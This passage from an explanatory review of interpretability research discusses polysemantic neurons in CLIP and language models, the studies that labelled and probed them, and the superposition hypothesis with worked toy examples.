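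These numbers probably make neurons look more interpretable than they are. In their preliminary survey of the layer, Goh and colleagues looked at optimized images, top dataset examples and the printed words that excite each neuron most, all of which show only its strongest activations. An Africa neuron would count as interpretable on this evidence even if nobody had noticed its medium activations. The sample also covers only the last layer, where the training objective acts most directly. The 18% isn't directly comparable with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in a scene classifier, because the long formulas Mu and Andreas used made a second meaning easier to find.

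The number of region neurons in RN50x4 depended on how they were defined. For 64 neurons, or 2.5%, the five words that excited the neuron most were all geographic. Including neurons that respond to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for Canada, raised the estimate to about 4%, and a more liberal definition gave up to 8%. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether to count a polysemantic neuron if only one of its meanings was a region.

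### Conjoined neurons

Some of the polysemantic neurons in CLIP respond to unrelated things with similarly spelled names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, because "actor" and "velociraptor" both end in "tor". Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined" because their meanings overlap superficially in one facet, here the written word, and then spread to different things in the other facets.

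A conjoined neuron starts from a shared visual pattern but also responds to pictures without that pattern, such as a photograph of Philadelphia. This differs from both explanations considered earlier for unit 55 in InceptionV1. A neuron that detected only the letters "Phil" would have one meaning, and a neuron that combined Philadelphia with an arbitrary second concept would have two independent meanings.

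They offer three possible reasons. The neuron may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the words. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as in very large type. Or combining concepts that already overlap may be an efficient way to fit more of them into the layer. If the first explanation is right, polysemanticity is partly a result of training history. The network would first learn a crude detector and then attach several meanings to it, and the neuron could stay shared even if sharing had no benefit once the network could tell the meanings apart. One could test this by tracking such a neuron through training to see whether it responded to the letters first.

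The evidence that conjoined neurons are a distinct phenomenon is weak so far. Goh and colleagues name only three and acknowledge that the links could be coincidences. If 18% of the layer's neurons are polysemantic, there are about 460 of them. Even if only 1% of those had similarly spelled meanings by chance, someone looking through the layer would find four or five.

### Concepts without a neuron

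CLIP recognizes far more things than it has dedicated neurons for. Goh and colleagues note that the vast majority of the people it recognizes have no such neuron. CLIP represents each of them with several neurons, often ones for related subjects, as with Mike Pence.

Models also differ in which concepts get their own neuron. Every model Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Australia, but only some had one for the United Kingdom. In the others, the United Kingdom seemed to share a neuron with the rest of Europe. Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain this. Goh and colleagues suspect that a concept is less likely to get its own neuron if it fits naturally into a larger category. If so, a list of one model's neurons is a partly accidental selection from the concepts it represents.

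They studied combinations by working backward from captions. If one ignores the positions of things in the picture, the match between a picture and a caption depends on

$$x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ contains the activations of the final layer's neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector, and $W$ is a matrix. For a fixed caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight per neuron, so it is a direction in the layer's activation space. Goh and colleagues computed these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous" and used a sparse method to find the few neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the others:

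| Emotion | Approximate combination of neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

To check the approximation, the researchers artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron in each combination while the model processed a blank image. This improved the match with the corresponding emotion word, so these neurons do affect the output as predicted. However, the combinations look neat partly because the researchers manually removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters. Other combinations reflect less well on the model, such as the one for "pressured", which includes a neuron for Asian culture.

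They also trained a linear classifier on the same neurons to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a penalty that forced most of its weights to zero. It used an average of about three of the 2,560 neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Many of the weights make sense. One bird neuron, for example, counts as evidence for eagles, magpies and albatrosses. But a less restricted classifier on the same model got 74.2% of images right with its first guess, which is a much harder test. A lot of useful information must therefore lie outside the few neurons most obviously relevant to a class.

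The combinations in these examples are readable because each neuron in them is readable. San Francisco is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that CLIP can often recognise the city in a photograph, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't break down into neurons for things like "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the model represents it as a direction or some more complicated shape in activation space, which a catalogue of individual neurons would not reveal.

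### Misleading CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds both to an object and to its name, writing the name on a different object might change the model's classification. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by printing a short text in eight places on each image, which altered about 7% to 8% of the pixels:

| Printed text | Intended misclassification | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
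| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found the attack text "shark" by trying class names, and the other three by looking at which texts excite particular neurons. A neuron that responds to piggy banks, for instance, also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The attacks are causal evidence that the link between word and object affects the model's output, and they show that people can predict a mistake by examining a neuron. They don't show that the mistake depends on that neuron alone, because the text also changes many other activations. Testing that would require ablating the neuron while leaving the text in the picture.

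More recent evidence suggests that CLIP uses partly separate components to process text and objects. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) applies dictionary learning to the attention heads of transformer versions of CLIP and finds some units that respond to printed text in otherwise unrelated images and others that respond to objects.

### What CLIP's neurons contribute to the output

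The studies so far mostly describe what excites a neuron. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, asked what a neuron adds to the picture's final vector, using a transformer version of the image encoder. Ablation isn't very informative in this model, because other neurons make up for the loss. The neurons also have almost no direct effect on the output. They act mainly through the attention heads in later layers, so Gandelsman and colleagues computed that contribution:

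$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h,i} p_i(I)\, a_i^h(I)\, P W^h w_n$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ of image $I$, and $w_n$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Attention head $h$ gives position $i$ the weight $a_i^h(I)$ and transforms $w_n$ with the matrix $W^h$. The matrix $P$ then maps the result into the space that images share with captions, where one can compare it directly with words.

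Each neuron's contribution was large for less than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space described it well. A neuron can still have more than one meaning, because one direction can point partly toward several concepts. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction by a weighted sum of word vectors. The sum for one neuron included "snowy", "frost" and "advent", which could all relate to winter. Another included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images that neuron affected most showed both cars and boats.

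Gandelsman and colleagues consider such neurons polysemantic. The second example is debatable, since yachts, convertibles and limousines, which also activate the neuron, could all belong to one topic, luxury travel. The long lists of words aren't strong evidence of polysemanticity either. The method needed up to 128 descriptions per neuron to approach the model's original accuracy, and that many terms can approximate almost any direction fairly well, whether or not each term is a separate meaning.

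Their experiment with misleading pictures is more convincing. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they selected neurons that favour "deer" over "dog" and collected the other words associated with these neurons. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes containing a dog and some of the things those words named, and an image generator drew them. CLIP misclassified 22.7% of these pictures, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons and 3.3% when they were the words most similar to the difference between the classes. On four other pairs of classes, the success rate was only 5% to 8%, though still higher than with any of the alternatives. The accidental overlaps between concepts in these neurons therefore affect CLIP's output, but usually not enough to outweigh the rest of the picture.

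Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a larger CLIP model of the kind Goh and colleagues had examined. In its last layer, replacing each neuron's contribution with its best single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and even four directions per neuron gave only 70.0%. A neuron has several effects because the attention heads that follow it attend to different positions and transform its activation differently. When Bu and Gandelsman treated each neuron-head pair as a separate unit, one direction per pair preserved the full 70.7%.

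Some neuron-head pairs are also more specific than the neuron. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. A label based on what activates the neuron would be correct but miss this difference. Bu and Gandelsman still found unrelated images among the top examples for some pairs, so the pairs don't eliminate polysemanticity.

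### Multimodal neurons in language models

CLIP's training explicitly rewards matching pictures with text, but multimodal neurons can also occur in a model trained without that objective. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues found them in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They used a system that passes pictures through an image encoder trained without any language, then through a single linear layer that converts the result into 196 input vectors for GPT-J. Only the linear layer was trained on captioned pictures, while GPT-J's own weights stayed fixed.

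The linear layer might have translated the pictures into words before they reached GPT-J. But the words closest to its output vectors matched the pictures no better than the words closest to random vectors did. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked for the translation inside GPT-J:

1. Let the system write a caption and pick a noun from it, such as "horse".
2. For each MLP neuron, multiply its value on the image vectors by the gradient of the noun's score with respect to that value. The product roughly estimates how much the neuron contributed to the noun.
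3. Take the neurons with the highest estimates and read off which words each one makes more likely when it is active.

One such neuron responds to the parts of pictures that show horses and makes words like "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. Ablating up to 6,400 of the top neurons reduced the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average, while ablating as many random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter as a group, but weaker evidence about any single neuron, because 6,400 is a large number even though it is only about 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons.

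"Multimodal" means something slightly different here than in CLIP. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to pictures of his name, whereas the horse neuron receives a picture and promotes words. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* uses a third definition for LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. It classifies a neuron by the 50 inputs that activate it most, and counts an input as multimodal if the neuron is highly active on both several image patches and several pieces of text. Later work extends the search to sound (*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, 2026) and to the units of sparse autoencoders (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026).

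## Polysemantic neurons in language models

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory from each step to the next. In one common type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, the memory is a list of numbers called cells. At step $t$ the network updates them as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of its old value each cell keeps, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new value $g_t$ it adds. Each cell has its own gates, so the cells form a privileged basis, as neurons do in an MLP.

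Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They found several cells with an obvious function. One tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and slowly falling until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger with deeper indentation. The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell developed on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

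These properties have exact definitions, so a cell is easy to check against the text. The examples prove that such cells exist, but not that they are typical.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks sentiment. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. Then they trained linear classifiers on the model's final state and looked at which units contributed most. One unit stood out, and its values on film reviews fell into two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

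A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews. A classifier that used all 4,096 units got 92.88%, so this unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that a linear classifier could learn from the model. The unit also affected what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed it at 1 during generation, the model produced favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it produced complaints, though some still contained a cheerful sentence.

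This evidence for a single meaningful unit is about as strong as any, since it covers both what the unit detects and what it does. But product reviews are an unusually favourable case. Whether a reviewer is happy predicts much of what comes next, so a dedicated sentiment unit is useful to a model trained only on reviews. Radford and colleagues stress how much the result depends on the training data, and they don't know why the model represents sentiment so cleanly. The accuracy figures also don't measure what else influences the unit.

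### Several patterns per neuron

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer's MLP layer as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's input weights are its key and its output weights are its value. Researchers still use this description, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

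Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of each neuron's 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word. In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

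The patterns recorded for a single neuron can overlap, so the figure of 3.6 per neuron is not a count of unrelated meanings. Geva and colleagues print all 25 passages for one neuron in the fifth layer, and 21 of them end with the word "press", as in pressing a button or a press conference. The student who examined this neuron recorded that ending as one pattern and also recorded a second pattern, news and the press, which covers four passages. Three of those four also end with "press". Only one student examined each neuron, so we don't know how far another would have agreed.

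However, 25 passages are a tiny sample. The training text has over 100 million tokens, and between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. The average neuron must therefore have been active at roughly ten million positions or more, most of which the study did not examine.

Geva and colleagues also converted each neuron's value vector into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top-ranked word with the one that actually followed the neuron's top passage. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess, so some neurons respond to a context and promote the word that follows it. However, on at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every neuron in it. Even with a perfect label for each neuron, one would usually have to combine the effects of many neurons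 to see what the layer predicts.

### The BERT illusion

A person who reads a neuron's top examples and finds a clear pattern can still be wrong about the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this when they repeated the same search on different collections of text. BERT is a transformer that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. For coordinate 221 of that vector, the top sentences had the following in common:

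| Collection | Pattern in the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | What a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | An event on a particular date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket |

Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have had a neat label and no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested whether this was common. They used four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total, and showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single coordinates and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions. Across the four collections, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

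"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives three reasons why a neuron can seem to encode one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a search of one collection never reaches the others. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so even a random direction tends to have coherent top examples. Third, people are good at finding patterns, and some annotators found almost three times as many per set of sentences as others.

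A label such as "questions about songs" implies that these questions activate the neuron and that other inputs don't. The neuron's top examples are poor evidence for either claim. They show that a few questions about songs activate it strongly, but not whether most do, and they can't reveal a response to anything missing from the dataset searched. Searching a larger dataset helps only if it is also more varied.

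Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of pairs of a coordinate and a word. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

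The study is weaker evidence about neurons than its wording suggests, because the coordinates it calls neurons belong to BERT's output vector. That vector has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to do better than random directions. Later work on MLP layers confirmed that the problem with top examples also applies to real neurons.

### Softmax linear units

If neurons are hard to understand because several features share them, perhaps one could train a model in which features share less. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic by replacing the nonlinearity in the MLP layers with

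$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is the softmax function. It is close to 1 for a coordinate much larger than all the others, and small for the rest. Neurons therefore suppress one another, and SoLU shrinks a feature less if the feature has a neuron to itself. For example, suppose a feature adds a vector of length 4 in a layer with four neurons. If the feature uses one neuron, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If it is spread evenly over all four, SoLU turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

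On its own, the SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. The models then performed as well as ordinary ones at every size tested, up to 50 billion parameters.

To compare the neurons, three of the researchers looked at the text that most strongly activated each one, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model:

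| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain is clear for the smaller models. For the largest, it is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the effect shrank, but they suggest that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated things that take more than two minutes to recognize.

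The new models did let the researchers understand neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. Many neurons in the early layers combined tokens into words or recognized a token in a particular language. For example, there were separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only if they counted people. Some neurons in the last layers did the reverse of the early ones and helped to spell out a word token by token.

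LayerNorm probably undoes part of SoLU's effect. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread over many neurons, LayerNorm scales it back up before later layers receive it. Anyone examining the activations before LayerNorm sees only small values and may ignore them. One of the researchers checked this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but he found the difference striking.

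Some features seem to have moved onto single neurons, while others became harder to see. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed the features spread across neurons and recovered when LayerNorm let them through, which suggests that the model's performance depends on them. In a note added later, the researchers write that their measure, whether a neuron looks monosemantic at high activations, turned out to be a poor guide to whether it is monosemantic in general, especially when a model is designed to look good at high activations.

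### Automated labels and their scores

Nobody can read the top examples of every neuron in a large model, but a language model can. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it, one model is the subject and another is the explainer. The procedure has three steps:

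1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on every token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

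$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat a, a)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(\hat a)\,\mathrm{var}(a)}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are useless. The square of the score is the share of the variation in activation that the description accounts for.

This was an advance over reading examples by eye because descriptions could now be tested by their predictions. But only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a description that accounted for more than half of the variation, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly and that even GPT-4's were worse than human-written ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its description, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. They also rose for subject models trained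 with different activation functions, which is consistent with the results for SoLU.

The 1.7% is not the share of monosemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on $m$ unrelated features and 0 on everything else, and each feature occurs on a small share $p$ of all tokens. If the description covers one of the features perfectly and omits the others, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - mp}{m(1 - p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

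With two features the score is about 0.71, so a description that misses half of what the neuron does could still be among the best 1.7%. With five features it is 0.45. If the description lists all the features, the score is 1 even if they are unrelated. A high score therefore means that the description is fairly complete, but the neuron may still have several meanings. A low score can mean that the neuron has many meanings, that it has one that is hard to put into words, or that GPT-4 missed something obvious.

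*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) held the same labels to a stricter standard, treating each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to a certain concept and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence in GPT-4's simulations had high error rates. The study also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carry the named concept in the model's computation, and found little or no effect. This test is demanding because a concept shared by many neurons will survive a change to one of them. But people who want to use a label to predict or control a model need it to pass a similar test.

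### Sparse probing

One can also begin with a feature and look for the neurons that represent it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for over 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, that could use at most $k$ neurons of a layer:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i h_i\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

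Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $S$ is the set of chosen neurons, and $\hat z$ is the estimated probability that the feature is present. If a probe with $k = 1$ works well, a neuron in the layer closely tracks the feature. If the probe works well only with several neurons, the feature may be spread over them.

Probes with one neuron worked well for detecting the general context of a text, such as its language. One neuron was active on French and almost nothing else. Another was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Gurnee and colleagues also ablated these neurons. In the smallest model, ablating a single neuron for French raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the error rose by only 0.2%. Presumably other neurons in the larger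 model perform much of the same function.

They believe these neurons are monosemantic but explain why this is hard to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, so one first has to decide what counts as French. Then one would have to rule out every rare feature that might also activate the neuron, and a rare feature won't show up in a random sample. They suggest taking text that should contain no French and looking at the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

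Common measures of accuracy can also hide a neuron's second meaning. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the test data, yet titles caused fewer than half of its activations in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active on 960 of 1,000 title tokens in a test and on 10 of 1,000 other tokens. If other tokens are 100 times as common as title tokens in ordinary text, the neuron will be active on 1,000 of them for every 960 title tokens. The actual neuron's remaining activations were on section headings, so it had a broader meaning rather than an unrelated second one.

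Pairs of words gave the opposite result. "Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" apart, so a model needs to recognize the pair. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 such pairs and found many neurons in the early layers that seemed to detect a pair almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to "prime factors" among many other things, but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe". This MLP neuron shows the same problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues described.

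The model can still recognize the pairs by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other things, some more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron. Only "social security" activates all three, and the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other phrase in the data. This method works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at each token, so two pairs can't add up to a false signal, whereas two objects in the same picture can.

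A probe may need several neurons even without this kind of sharing. For example, a probe for "athlete" may need several because the model has one neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this case is recognizable because usually only one of the neurons is active at a time. But if the feature is a combination, such as a living female soccer player, the relevant neurons are active together, just as they are for "social security", so probing doesn't distinguish combination from sharing.

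As expected, the larger models had more dedicated neurons on average, but some features lost their dedicated neuron as models grew. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis online.

### Labelling neurons by several meanings

If most neurons have several meanings, a single label will describe most of them poorly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore produces several descriptions for each neuron. A language model reads the neuron's top examples and writes down every pattern that might matter. A second step splits these patterns into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. The method then rewrites one description from each group up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations, again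 scored by correlation.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

(The ranges are over layers.) Rewriting a description in response to its score clearly helps. We can't tell from the experiment how much splitting the descriptions helps, because the main comparison is with the same method without the rewriting. Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 neurons that were active most often in each layer, rather than a random sample.

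NeuronScope splits a neuron's behaviour into pieces with different descriptions but doesn't test whether the pieces are unrelated, so its count of meanings has the same weakness as the 3.6 patterns of 2020. For one neuron in Llama, an existing method gave the single label "names of certain American cities", most of them university towns. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are three guesses about how broad one meaning is. Another neuron received six descriptions, all about computer code, including one for the "#" that begins a comment in Python and another for the start of any line with a comment.

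The scores are hard to compare with the 2023 ones because the simulators and the texts are different. The best average, 0.66, accounts for only about 44% of the variation in activation. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. If the method compares each description with everything the neuron does, a perfect description of one of five equally common meanings can't score above 0.45. Having the simulator use all of a neuron's descriptions together could avoid this.

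For some purposes, a complete list of a neuron's meanings may not be necessary. Researchers who traced particular behaviours through small sets of neurons in 2026 mainly needed to know what each neuron did on the relevant inputs.

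## Superposition as an explanation of polysemanticity

Researchers observe polysemanticity when, for example, a neuron responds to both cats and cars. Superposition is a hypothesized cause, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer with 500 neurons represents 2,000 features, some of its neurons have to respond to several. But Barez and colleagues point out that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't show that superposition caused them.

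People often treat superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms. Chan wrote the blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* after seeing researchers and grantmakers do this, which sometimes led to confused research proposals. The distinction matters in practice because no rotation can give every feature its own axis when features are in superposition, whereas a single rotation can if a layer has no more features than neurons and the feature directions are orthogonal.

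The idea of superposition is older than the research on polysemantic neurons in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trace it to work on word embeddings by Sanjeev Arora and others, who suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one for each sense.

### Nearly orthogonal directions and sparse features

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions grows exponentially with $n$. One can see this by picking vectors at random whose entries are all $1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of $n$ coin flips, so it exceeds $\epsilon$ in size with a probability of at most $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ vectors form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, a set of $N$ vectors with no overlap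 above $\epsilon$ must exist whenever

$$N \le e^{n\epsilon^2/4}$$

For 10,000 neurons and overlaps of at most 0.1, this bound guarantees 72 billion directions. For 1,000 neurons it guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 orthogonal directions that already fit. The real maximum is higher than the bound, but the example shows that the advantage of allowing overlap depends on wide layers or a tolerance for larger overlaps.

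Small overlaps can add up. If ten features are active and each has an overlap of +0.1 with an inactive eleventh, the readout for the eleventh is 1, as if it were fully present. This false signal is called interference. When the directions are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, so ten active features in 10,000 dimensions typically produce interference of about 0.03. Thousands of active features would produce much more.

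The hypothesis therefore also assumes that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. This is plausible for language, since most text isn't about horses or written in Go. The number of features active at once then limits a layer much more than the total number it could represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how wide the layer must be. If one fixed linear map has to read out every combination of $k$ active features, the required width grows almost with the square of $k$. If a decoder instead searches for the few features that best explain each activation vector, the required width grows only about in proportion to $k$. In both cases, the width depends on the total number of possible features only through a logarithm.

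### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand. Give three features the directions

$$f_1 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, \tfrac12\right), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, \tfrac12\right), \quad f_3 = (0, -1)$$

Three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, where the dot product of each pair is −1/2. Applying a ReLU to the dot product of the activation vector and a feature's direction reads out that feature.

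| Active features, each with value 1 | Activation vector | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readouts for the other two are −1/2 before the ReLU and 0 after it, so the result is exact. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reduces the other's readout to half its true value. A decoder designed for inputs with at most two active features could still recover both. But no decoder can recover all three at once, because they cancel out and leave the same vector as an input with no active features.

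The second coordinate is 0.5 whether feature 1 or feature 2 is active, so it is polysemantic. Someone who looked only at this coordinate couldn't tell the two apart, although the layer as a whole represents them perfectly.

How well this arrangement works depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on half of all inputs, more inputs activate several features than exactly one, and errors are frequent.

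The coordinates in this example aren't neurons in the strict sense, since no nonlinearity acts on them. Applying a ReLU to the activation vector itself would turn feature 3 into (0, 0), erasing it. A layer of real neurons can therefore arrange features in fewer ways than the geometry alone allows.

### The toy model

The example shows that superposition can work, but not that training would produce it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small network whose features they knew, because they had made up the data. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

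$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same direction to write the feature and to read it. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. Representing another feature reduces the error on that feature, but the interference adds at least as much error, so a linear network keeps only the $m$ most important features. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless whenever only one feature is active, as in the triangle. A negative bias $b$ can also cancel small positive interference, although it reduces the true values too.

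A network with two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance, when trained on dense data, represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues found that a feature switches abruptly between being ignored and being superposed. A simplified version shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is one dimension for two features, each is either 0 or 1, and each is 1 with probability $p$. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I \le 1$. With the biases at zero, compare two options:

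- Ignore the second feature, with $W = (1, 0)$. The expected loss is $Ip$.
- Give the features opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$. The features then cancel out when both are active, and the expected loss is $(1 + I)p^2$.

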